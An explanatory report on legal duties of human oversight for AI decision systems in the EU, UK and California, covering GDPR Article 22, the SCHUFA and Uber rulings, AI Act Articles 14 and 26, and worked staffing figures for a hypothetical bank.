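# Human oversight requirements for deployed AI systems: the laws, the forms of oversight and the effect on review work

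## What it means for a person to oversee an AI system in use

Human oversight of an AI system means assigning a person to watch the system while it is in use and giving them the ability to correct, override or stop it. Lawmakers have turned to it as software has begun to make or shape decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or a welfare payment. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a survey by the scholar Ben Green for its count of more than forty government policies that require some human involvement in algorithmic decisions. These policies differ a good deal in what the person has to do, and therefore in how much paid work they create.

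A bank that scores loan applications with an AI system illustrates the range of positions a human overseer can hold. The software company that develops and sells the system is the *provider*, and the bank, which uses it in its own work, is the *deployer*. A bank that builds its own system is both. The system estimates how likely each applicant is to repay and turns that estimate into an approval or a refusal. In this example, which uses invented round numbers, 10,000 applications come in each month and the system marks 3,000 of them for refusal. The bank can give a loan officer any of five positions.

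| Position | What the officer does | What happens if the officer does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approving every decision | Signs each grant and each refusal | No applicant gets an answer |
| Approving only refusals | Signs the 3,000 refusals | Grants go out, refusals wait |
| Monitoring while the system acts | Watches decisions on a screen and can halt them | All 10,000 decisions take effect |
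| Answering complaints | Reopens a file when an applicant asks | The refusal stands |
| Setting and auditing the rules | Fixes limits in advance, checks samples and totals later | The system keeps running under the old rules |

An officer who approves every decision is a *human in the loop*, meaning that no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. An officer who approves only refusals is in the loop for those decisions alone. This can be a sensible way to save review time, because the bank loses its own money on a bad loan and so has good reason to watch for those, while the harm from a wrongful refusal falls mostly on the applicant. An officer who monitors is a *human on the loop*, meaning that the system acts by itself and the person can step in. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the phrase "over the loop" for setting and auditing the rules, and warns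 that harm to an individual is discovered late under this form of oversight. It advises combining the positions according to the stakes. At the bank, that might mean monitoring ordinary loans and requiring an officer's signature for loans above a certain sum.

Answering complaints is *review on request*, in which a person reconsiders the decision only if the applicant asks. Under Article 18 of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive (Council of the EU, 2023), an applicant whose creditworthiness check involves automated processing can get an explanation of the check, give their own view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses credit has to tell the applicant about the automation and the right to human assessment. These rules apply if any part of the check was automated, even if an officer signed the refusal. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data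 protection law, covers only solely automated decisions, meaning those in which nobody with the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome took part.

A directive obliges governments to write its rules into national law, so the borrower's right depends on whether they have done so. The credit rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). Spain had not adopted its reform by that date, as Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) reported the next day.

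### Being present and being able to prevent harm

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue against ranking the five positions by closeness to the decision, which would make the officer who signs everything the strongest safeguard. They replace the picture of a loop with a causal test of whether the process would still produce a decision without the person. If it would not, the person is a "gate", and in the loop. If the process finishes by default but the person could have prevented, changed or overridden the result, the person is a "switch", and on the loop.

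A scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 ranks levels by how much authority the machine has. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a human approves it. At level six, the computer carries out its suggestion unless a human vetoes it within a limited time. The two levels can look nearly the same to a bank officer, who sees a suggestion and a button on the screen in both cases. But when the officer is away, a level six system carries out every suggestion once the time to veto runs out, while a level five system waits for approval.

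The test must also be applied to each type of decision separately. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route around traffic. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. If a bank requires human approval only for refusals, it has a human in the loop for refusals and possibly no one overseeing grants.

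Timing also matters, specifically whether the officer can act before a decision takes effect. If the bank holds the day's decisions overnight and an officer checks them in the morning, Baum and Laux still count this as real-time oversight with a delay, because the officer can stop a bad decision. Someone who reads the logs a week later can only change how the system treats future applicants. Review on request doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the officer corrects an individual refusal after it has taken effect. This can repair a harm, but only for applicants who ask for a review.

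None of this guarantees protection. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared to monitor the system and who can step in and substantially reduce the risk. An officer who has to click "approve" 10,000 times a month and stops reading the files is still in the loop by definition, but oversees nothing. Approving a system's output without really examining it is called *rubber-stamping*. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared monitor may protect applicants better than compulsory human approval. Their reasoning seems right, but the paper is conceptual, and experiments are needed to show how often real monitors do better.

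*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides effective oversight into monitoring and intervention. To monitor, the officer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the officer needs the skill and authority to act, and a step that is feasible in the time available. An officer who sees the score but not the payslips lacks the information to monitor. One who sees the payslips but has ninety seconds per file, and a manager who disapproves of every override (a rejection or change of the system's output), cannot intervene effectively. In both cases the bank has made the officer responsible for preventing harm without providing the means to do so.

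A subtler obstacle is that an officer who has approved scores for some years may come to judge risk the way the system scores it. Baum and Laux describe a clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger developed from an early-warning system's alerts. Such a person can still override the system, but has partly lost the independent judgment they need to know when to do so.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of *high-risk systems*, which are systems that a law places under strict duties because of their use. Credit scoring was already in that class in the draft, as Global Relay noted. The duties for such systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Act requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and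 Ruschemeier (2025) object that this focus on the provider does too little about design and context as causes of the bias. Context includes the officer's workload, which the bank sets.

An organisation can benefit legally from merely having a human present. When a right applies only to solely automated decisions, the organisation has a motive to announce that a human is in the loop without saying what that human does. *Humanwashing* (2026) discusses this practice, which it calls humanwashing.

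### Why lawmakers require a person

Lawmakers are often vague about the purpose of having a person oversee an AI system. The AI Act's preamble refers to people overseeing how systems function, ensuring that deployers use them as intended and addressing their impacts (*Recital 73*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Crootof and colleagues found that policymakers rarely specify the role they intend a human to play, and listed nine possible roles. Five are most relevant to oversight as a job: catching errors, protecting dignity, giving someone responsibility, providing a route of appeal and keeping people employed.

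The standard example of human review catching errors comes from Michigan, where the unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to find fraud. Without any human involvement, the system flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds when they didn't answer. A later audit found an error rate of 93%. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44% of the fraud allegations were wrong, which is still a terrible error rate. The reviewers probably made a difference, although the comparison is not a controlled one, since the cases that reached them may have been different from the start. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination.

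The argument from dignity holds that deciding something important by machine treats the applicant as a file rather than a person, even if the decision is correct. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called the idea anachronistic. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version easier to accept, in which the human matters for what they do, such as hearing the applicant out or noticing that a year of low income was a year of parental leave.

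Accountability means that somebody answers for the decision. Holding the officer overseeing the system accountable is fair only if they had the power, information and time to decide otherwise. Without these, the officer becomes what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame that belongs to those who designed, bought or deployed the system.

An applicant who doesn't know why the bank refused can hardly contest the decision, so an appeal process needs reasons, and a person can often give them where a complex model cannot. People also seem more willing to accept a decision when a human plays a larger part in it. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw decisions as less legitimate as AI involvement rose, although the origin of the data affected their views far more.

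Human oversight can also serve to protect jobs, which is the purpose its beneficiaries are least likely to state openly. Crootof and colleagues call this the "warm body" role, which a person fulfils just by being present, however well or badly they contribute. They suspect that professionals present job protection as error correction, and cite the American Medical Association's preference for the phrase "augmented intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". Sometimes both motives are genuine, which makes them hard to distinguish.

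These purposes can conflict. An officer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. An officer who explains decisions needs to understand the system but doesn't need that power, and one the bank employs to take the blame needs neither. Requiring doctors to review an AI system's output in order to protect their jobs harms patients if the doctors add more mistakes than they remove. A requirement that lowers accuracy may still be defensible on grounds of dignity, but then lawmakers should defend it on those grounds. If they don't state a requirement's purpose, no one can judge whether it worked.

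### Review and annotation

"Human in the loop" can mean overseeing an AI system or helping to train it, which complicates any count of jobs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to separate origins in aviation, where the human prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises the consequential act; and machine learning, where human input helps to train the model. The phrase can therefore describe both a manager who may override a hiring recommendation and a worker who labels examples to train a system.

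*Annotation* means labelling or rating data by hand so that developers can train or test AI systems on it. At the bank's software supplier, annotators might mark the income line on thousands of scanned payslips so that the system learns to find it. No applicant is waiting on this work, and the annotators have no power to stop the bank from refusing a loan. A reviewer at the bank, by contrast, works on live cases, needs to know about lending, and must have some authority over the result.

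Demand for review can also grow with a system's success, because it depends on how many decisions the system makes, while developers may need less annotation once the system performs well enough. The two kinds of work can overlap, since a provider may use reviewers' corrections as training data. Still, a law that requires a loan officer to reconsider refusals does not itself require anyone to label a payslip.

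### From legal duty to employment

A legal duty to oversee an AI system affects employment in four steps. First, a legal trigger, such as a bank refusing credit after an automated check, makes the duty apply. Second, the law, or the bank's interpretation of it, determines the form of oversight. Third, that form, the number of cases and the minutes spent on each determine the hours of work. Fourth, the bank covers those hours by hiring, contracting the work out, or adding it to the duties of existing staff.

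The invented bank's review work depends heavily on the form of oversight. At ten minutes a file, approving all 10,000 decisions takes about 1,670 hours a month, which is the work of eleven full-time employees at 150 hours each. If staff approve only the refusals, they need 500 hours, or a little over three employees. If staff review only the refusals that applicants ask them to, 60 half-hour reviews a month take a fifth of one employee's time.

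The bank is under pressure to shorten each review. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that meaningful oversight uses up the time, attention and expertise that automation was meant to free. A bank that cuts each review from ten minutes to two needs about two officers instead of eleven to approve everything, and every decision is still signed.

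The legal duty of oversight adds eleven posts compared with running the system unsupervised. But if officers spent half an hour on every application before the system arrived, the bank had about 33 of them, so the loan department has still lost about 22 posts.

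## Rights that apply when no human took the decision

The oldest laws on automated decisions give people rights when no human took the decision, but don't require anyone to supervise the machine. France's data protection act of 1978 barred companies and public bodies from judging someone's behaviour solely on an automated profile, and a 1995 EU directive spread a similar rule across the member states. The directive's rule was succeeded by Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018 and covers any software that uses personal data, whether or not it is called AI.

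### Article 22, step by step

Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Each of these conditions has its own test.

A *decision* can be almost anything that settles how an organisation treats someone. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that the term does little to limit the article's scope. A letter refusing a loan is a decision, and so is blocking an account without sending a letter.

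The word *solely* matters most for employment. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read it as requiring a human in the loop. That reading is a little loose, because a decision may still be solely automated in law if the human only rubber-stamps it. The EU's data protection authorities warned in 2018 guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data.

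A decision has *legal effects* if it changes someone's rights, for example by ending a contract or denying a benefit. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of *similarly significant* effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

If a decision meets all these tests, the organisation may take it only under one of three exceptions. The first is that the decision is necessary for a contract with the person. Under the 2018 guidelines, an employer with an exceptionally high volume of applications might need software to do the initial screening, but saving money alone does not make the software necessary. The second is that a law authorises the decision and sets its own safeguards. The third is explicit consent, which rarely helps an employer, because someone who needs the job is hardly free to refuse. Stricter conditions apply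 to sensitive data such as health records.

An organisation that relies on contract or consent must offer review on request, which lets the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. It must also tell people that no human takes the decision and give them meaningful information about the logic. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a February 2025 case about a refused mobile phone contract, the EU Court of Justice held that this information must explain the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data.

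Article 22 therefore requires somebody to take a real part in every decision unless an exception applies, in which case the organisation needs only enough staff to deal with the people who object.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the contract exception in Article 22, as part of a package on data rules that is separate from the omnibus that postponed parts of the AI Act. Under its draft, a fully automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. The member states no longer seem to support this change. The digital rights network EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that it appeared to have gone from their first compromise text. They announced their common position on 21 October 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's article on that position the next day, *EU member states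 finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, did not mention any change to Article 22, and noted that the European Parliament had yet to agree its own position. The package was still a proposal on 17 November, when Turki reported on a trade union institute's study of it in *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), so it has not changed Article 22.

### When the score is the decision

Lenders often buy a credit score from another company and then decide for themselves whether to lend. For years this looked like a way around Article 22, because the scoring company could argue that it had only supplied the score, and the lender could argue that an employee had made the decision.

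The EU Court of Justice closed most of that gap on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it had used for the score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculated scores but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

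The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low. The judges also worried about a gap in the law. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, applicants could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, which had the information, and the bank could not explain the score because it lacked that information.

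The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which binds a company whether or not anyone invokes it. Because the article is worded as a right, companies could previously argue that they were free to automate until someone complained.

The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to satisfy the law by placing an employee at the end of the process. If a loan officer signs every refusal but follows the score almost automatically, the credit agency already made the decision when it produced the score. The judges did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for this to apply, so national courts have to decide that from the facts. The obvious evidence is how often officers depart from the score, but it is ambiguous because officers who check carefully will also agree with a good score most of the time.

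### The Uber and Ola cases

The SCHUFA case concerned a machine's influence on a human decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had ruled on a more direct version of the problem on 4 April 2023, in claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

Uber had dismissed drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software flagged them for fraud. It told the court that specialists at its office in Kraków had reviewed the cases. The lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal judges did not, because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge these employees had and nothing indicated that any of them had spoken to the drivers. They concluded that the human involvement was not much more than a purely symbolic act, and ordered Uber to explain the decisions. When Uber did not fully comply, an Amsterdam court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further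 day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to explain how it used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions about drivers. Like OQ, the drivers were trying to find out how a score had affected them.

Commentary from 2026 is usually about a different Uber case, in which the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000. Sterling reported the decision on 21 August in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, and Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, ranks the fine as the second-largest ever issued under the GDPR. It covers breaches of Article 22 and of the duty to inform drivers, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary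 by the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. The effect was significant because a blocked driver could no longer take rides and earn money, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, France's regulator.

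The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, argued that a human should have reviewed the decisions first (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). Uber has appealed, and no court has issued a final ruling.

The 2023 ruling is more useful than the fine for judging token reviewers, because the regulator based its finding on what CNIL called a "complete absence of human intervention" and did not have to decide how much intervention would have been enough. The next dispute may be over that question. According to Hennis, Uber maintains that people are involved in these decisions today, and a court could ask the same questions about them that the Amsterdam judges asked about the staff in Kraków. For platform workers, the EU's Platform Work Directive goes further than Article 22 by requiring a human to take the decision to suspend or close an account.

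Hennis also argues that a company cannot pass the duty of human involvement to its software supplier, because the duty falls on whoever decides about the person. After the SCHUFA ruling, that can include the supplier of a score, but the company that uses the score still has the duty. In employment, the review work therefore tends to stay close to the deployer. I think Hennis goes too far in ruling out any outside reviewer, since a contractor with real power to reverse the employer's decision would seem to meet the test.

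### Britain's replacement

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the old article, a company needed one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision. Since 5 February 2026, as the law firm Kingsley Napley explains, it may automate such decisions generally, provided it applies safeguards and people can challenge the result.

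Four new articles set out these rules. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". *Rethinking creative fairness under the UK's new automated decision-making rules* points out that whoever applies that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Article 22B keeps tighter limits for sensitive data. The safeguards are in Article 22C, which requires the company to inform people about the decision, hear their representations, provide human intervention if they want it and let them contest the outcome. Article 22D lets a minister make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so a minister could in principle approve a form of review that a court would have found inadequate.

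The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already advised that a reviewer needs the "authority and competence" to go against the system's recommendation and must not rubber-stamp it, according to the Law Gazette. On 31 March 2026 it published draft guidance and a report on recruitment, using evidence from more than 30 employers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Many of the employers believed they had a human in the loop when they had no meaningful human involvement. This is probably the most telling finding for anyone trying to count review jobs, because an employer may sincerely say that people check its decisions and still be wrong.

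According to a guide published by Chambers, an employer can either accept that it is making automated decisions and apply the safeguards, or redesign the process so that people are meaningfully involved. In April 2026 the minister Ian Murray told a parliamentary committee that the government would require the regulator to write a further code of practice on AI and automated decisions, though its guidance will not be binding (Beyond the Vote, *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data*, 2026).

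Critics object to both parts of the British design. Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government's approach and the 2025 Act had "decimated" protections against automated decisions, Computer Weekly reported. The legal charity Public Law Project (2023), responding to an earlier bill, had called for safeguards wherever automation plays a significant role, even if a human reviews the result. People would then have had no need to argue about whether the human review was genuine. The 2025 Act did not adopt this proposal, and SCHUFA does not bind British courts because it was decided after the UK had left the EU.

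The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. The report calls the UK's legal landscape "patchy and confused" and warns that people often don't know that AI affects them. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee wants a reviewer who is informed and independent enough to reach a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, who advises a UK government department on science but wrote in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

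The committee's standard is more demanding than the regulator's older one, because an officer may have full authority to reject the software's recommendation and still see the case only as the software presents it. To meet the committee's standard, reviewers would need the original file, and might have to form a view before they see the score, which takes longer. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counts 20 recommendations from the committee, including a duty to disclose when AI is in use. The standard is also a recommendation, and none of them takes effect unless the government acts.

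### California's three conditions

Among American privacy laws, California's comes closest to the European approach, and its test of human involvement is written into the rule itself. The state's regulations on automated decision-making technology received final approval in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including those on lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

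The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teaches employers much the same test in its conference slides and adds that rubber-stamping does not count.

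If nobody meets these conditions, the business must notify people before using the technology, explain on request how it reached the decision, and generally let them opt out. It can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. A business can therefore comply in California as it can in Britain, by having a small team answer appeals.

An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by producing a score that the decision-maker treats as a key factor. That wording would have covered many of the same cases as SCHUFA, but the state's privacy agency dropped it in 2025 after businesses objected. Under the final text, the rules don't apply if a competent person really analyses the score and the rest of the file, however much weight that person gives the score.

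### The incentive to add the cheapest person

In all three places, adding a person can take a decision outside the rules. The law firm Shoosmiths, in *Humans in the lead* (2026), distinguishes two roles for human review. Review can determine whether a decision is solely automated, or the law can require it once a decision is automated. The first role gives companies an incentive to hire reviewers who cost as little as possible and change nothing.

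The invented bank's workload shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose an employer's software rejects 3,000 job applicants a month, as many people as the bank refused. Examining every rejection for ten minutes takes 500 hours, while 60 half-hour reviews on request take only 30. Adding a person to every decision therefore saves staff time only if that person spends less than 36 seconds on each file. Nobody can weigh an application that quickly, so the employer saves time only if the human involvement is a sham. The break-even point rises as more people ask for reviews, but it reaches ten minutes only when a third of rejected applicants ask.

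This leaves out the cost of explaining decisions, which may make a sham review more attractive, and the risk of a fine, which makes it less attractive. The incentive to fake a review is strongest where no exception to Article 22 applies. An EU employer then cannot lawfully choose the 30 hours, and has to pay for 500 or pretend. A British employer can now choose the 30 hours openly, so the looser British law may reduce the number of both fake and real reviewers. Consumer lenders in the EU have less to gain from pretending, because the new credit rules give applicants a right to human review after any automated check.

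In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Ben Wagner uses the term *quasi-automation* for the inclusion of humans as a basic rubber-stamping mechanism in an otherwise completely automated system. He found versions of it in self-driving cars, police checks on air passengers and content moderation on Facebook. As the title suggests, the person can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they do not control. Wagner proposed judging such arrangements by the reviewer's working conditions, including the time allowed, the qualifications required, the information available and the authority to change the outcome.

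On paper, quasi-automation no longer works as an escape from Article 22, contrary to Wagner's concern, because courts and regulators no longer accept a human signature as sufficient. The Amsterdam judges asked what Uber's reviewers knew and whether they had spoken to the drivers, the EU Court of Justice examined how banks used SCHUFA's scores, and the British and Californian rules both require substantive human involvement. In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises the EU institutions' own data use, published a report on flawed assumptions about human oversight (Simmons & Simmons, *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

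A company that wrongly claims a human was involved in a decision can still succeed in practice, because someone has to disprove the claim. The duty to explain an automated decision applies only if the decision was solely automated, so the company can withhold the information an applicant would need to do this. More than 170 of Uber's French drivers overcame this obstacle by complaining together through a human rights organisation in 2020, and Uber was fined six years later.

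## Duties to design and staff high-risk systems for human oversight

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover a bank's loan decisions if a competent officer actually makes them, but the EU's AI Act still applies. The Act's oversight duties depend on a system's purpose, so a credit-scoring system needs people who are able to oversee it whether or not an officer makes the final decisions. The Act exempts some systems that only do minor preparatory work, but never systems that profile people, as credit scoring does.

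The AI Act and the GDPR can both apply to the same refusal. Complying with the AI Act doesn't make a solely automated refusal lawful under the GDPR. The system may also breach the AI Act even if an officer is involved enough in the decision to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR.

### What the provider has to build

Article 14 applies mainly to the provider. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The amount of oversight needed depends on those risks, the system's autonomy and where the deployer uses it.

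The provider can build a measure into the system where that is technically feasible, such as a screen that hides the credit score until the loan officer has opened the payslips. Instead or in addition, it can leave a measure to the deployer, such as having a senior officer check every refusal above a certain sum, but it must identify that measure before it puts the system on the market. The provider therefore has some influence over the bank's staffing, since a risk that it doesn't design away can become work for loan officers. It also has a commercial reason to leave few measures to the deployer, because a bank comparing two products will prefer the one that needs fewer people.

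Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable its overseers to do. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | What it could mean for a loan officer |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that the developer tested it on few self-employed applicants, and noticing if their refusals jump |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Seeing a warning about how readily people agree with a score |
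| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether a score of 62 is a probability of repayment or a rank among applicants |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Granting a loan that the system marked for refusal |
| Intervene in the operation or bring it to a safe stop | Halting the day's decisions without leaving applications half processed |

The list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so an officer who checks individual refusals may not need a stop button if a colleague has one. More importantly, the list sets out abilities that overseers must be given, and nothing in Article 14 obliges the officer to open any particular file. If officers could override every refusal but never did, that alone would not put anyone in breach, although a regulator might well ask whether the override was usable. The wording on automation bias is similarly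 weak, because the provider only has to help overseers remain aware of the bias and need not show that they resist it.

### Two people for each face match

The Act sets a minimum number of human reviewers only for *remote biometric identification*, which means picking people out at a distance, typically by comparing faces on a camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

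The requirement may add only one person to the staff. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two verifiers to come from different organisations and allows one of them to be the system's operator. Suppose a stadium's system flags 60 faces in an evening and each check takes two minutes. Checking each face twice takes four hours of work instead of two. Both people also have to be on duty at the same time, or a flagged face has to wait for its second check.

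The exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law treats the two-person check as disproportionate. Only a law can grant the exception, so a police force can't exempt itself. Police and border authorities are the most obvious users of such systems, so governments could remove much of the work the rule would otherwise create.

The police still may not take a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the output of a system that searches recorded footage. They must also get authorisation for a targeted search for a suspect, either beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decision a court can review. They don't need this authorisation to make a first identification from objective facts tied to the offence.

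### Whom the deployer has to assign

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the bank's own duties as a deployer. A deployer must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the provider's instructions, which makes the measures left to the deployer binding on it. The article otherwise leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources.

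The Act sets no ratio of overseers to decisions, minimum time per case or expected rate of overrides. It doesn't require the overseer to be an employee or to do the job full time. The invented bank, with its 10,000 applications a month, could assign eleven officers to approve every decision or one officer to watch a dashboard on some afternoons, and argue that either arrangement suited the risk. The Act doesn't define "support", which might include enough time and enough colleagues.

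Some of this vagueness is defensible, because the same article covers exam marking, hiring and the control of power grids, and no single ratio could suit them all. A required override rate would be worse than none, because officers would reject sound decisions to reach it. A minimum time per case is more reasonable, at least for uses such as credit or hiring, and lawmakers could have let the Commission set one.

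Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor how the system operates, report serious incidents, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, and deployers must tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. A bank that complies with the internal governance rules in financial services law automatically meets the monitoring duty. It must still assign competent overseers, but this rule probably means that the Act creates fewer new posts in a bank than in, say, a private recruitment agency.

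Proving that oversight works is harder than assigning it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. A chart can show who is responsible but not whether that person has the training or the time. The 2025 position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight is effective. Suppose a bank allows its loan officers ninety seconds per file. A checklist might confirm that an officer attended a course, but only an experiment, such as slipping wrong scores into the officer's queue and counting how many the officer caught, would expose the problem.

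Lawmakers have relaxed the Act's general training rule. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now requires them to take measures to support its development. The training requirement for overseers remains in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces.

### Later dates, and an exemption for older systems

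The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring, education and public benefits. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It postponed Articles 14 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay in its preamble to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected.

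The delay may matter less than the treatment of systems already in use. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system that reaches the EU market before the new date comes under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A bank that buys its scoring software in November 2027 and never modifies it might never have to assign an overseer under Article 26. But scoring models need updating as the economy changes, so much will depend on which updates count as substantial. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever their age.

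The amendments also narrow the range of products covered. They move industrial machinery to a part of the Act with fewer obligations. An AI component that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone.

Because of this timing, Articles 14 and 26 did not oblige banks or recruiters to hire more reviewers in 2026. Any that did may have been preparing for 2027 or complying with another law.

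### The unfinished standard

A harmonised standard could fill some of the gaps in Article 14. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that Europe's standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following one is voluntary, but once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

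In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard written for the AI Act. It covers providers' quality management and gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, is further behind. Germany's standards institute published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October, according to the page for DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

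The draft standard could still be finished quickly. CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies responsible, adopted an exceptional procedure that lets an AI standard skip the usual formal vote if its draft does well in the public enquiry. They then address the comments only in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A trade union that objected to the draft's treatment of workload, for example, might see no change in the first edition.

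The contents list that DIN published divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring. It lists clauses on how quickly an overseer must react, on overload, and on cases where human intervention in real time is technically infeasible. It also lists a clause on testing for automation bias, which would go beyond the awareness that Article 14 requires. The clauses on reaction time and overload could matter most for staffing. If a provider had to specify how fast someone must respond to an alert and how many alerts one person can handle, a deployer could work out how many people it needed.

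Until the standard is final, companies can use interim guidance. For example, the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

### Checking AI text instead of labelling it

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required deployers to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They can omit the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

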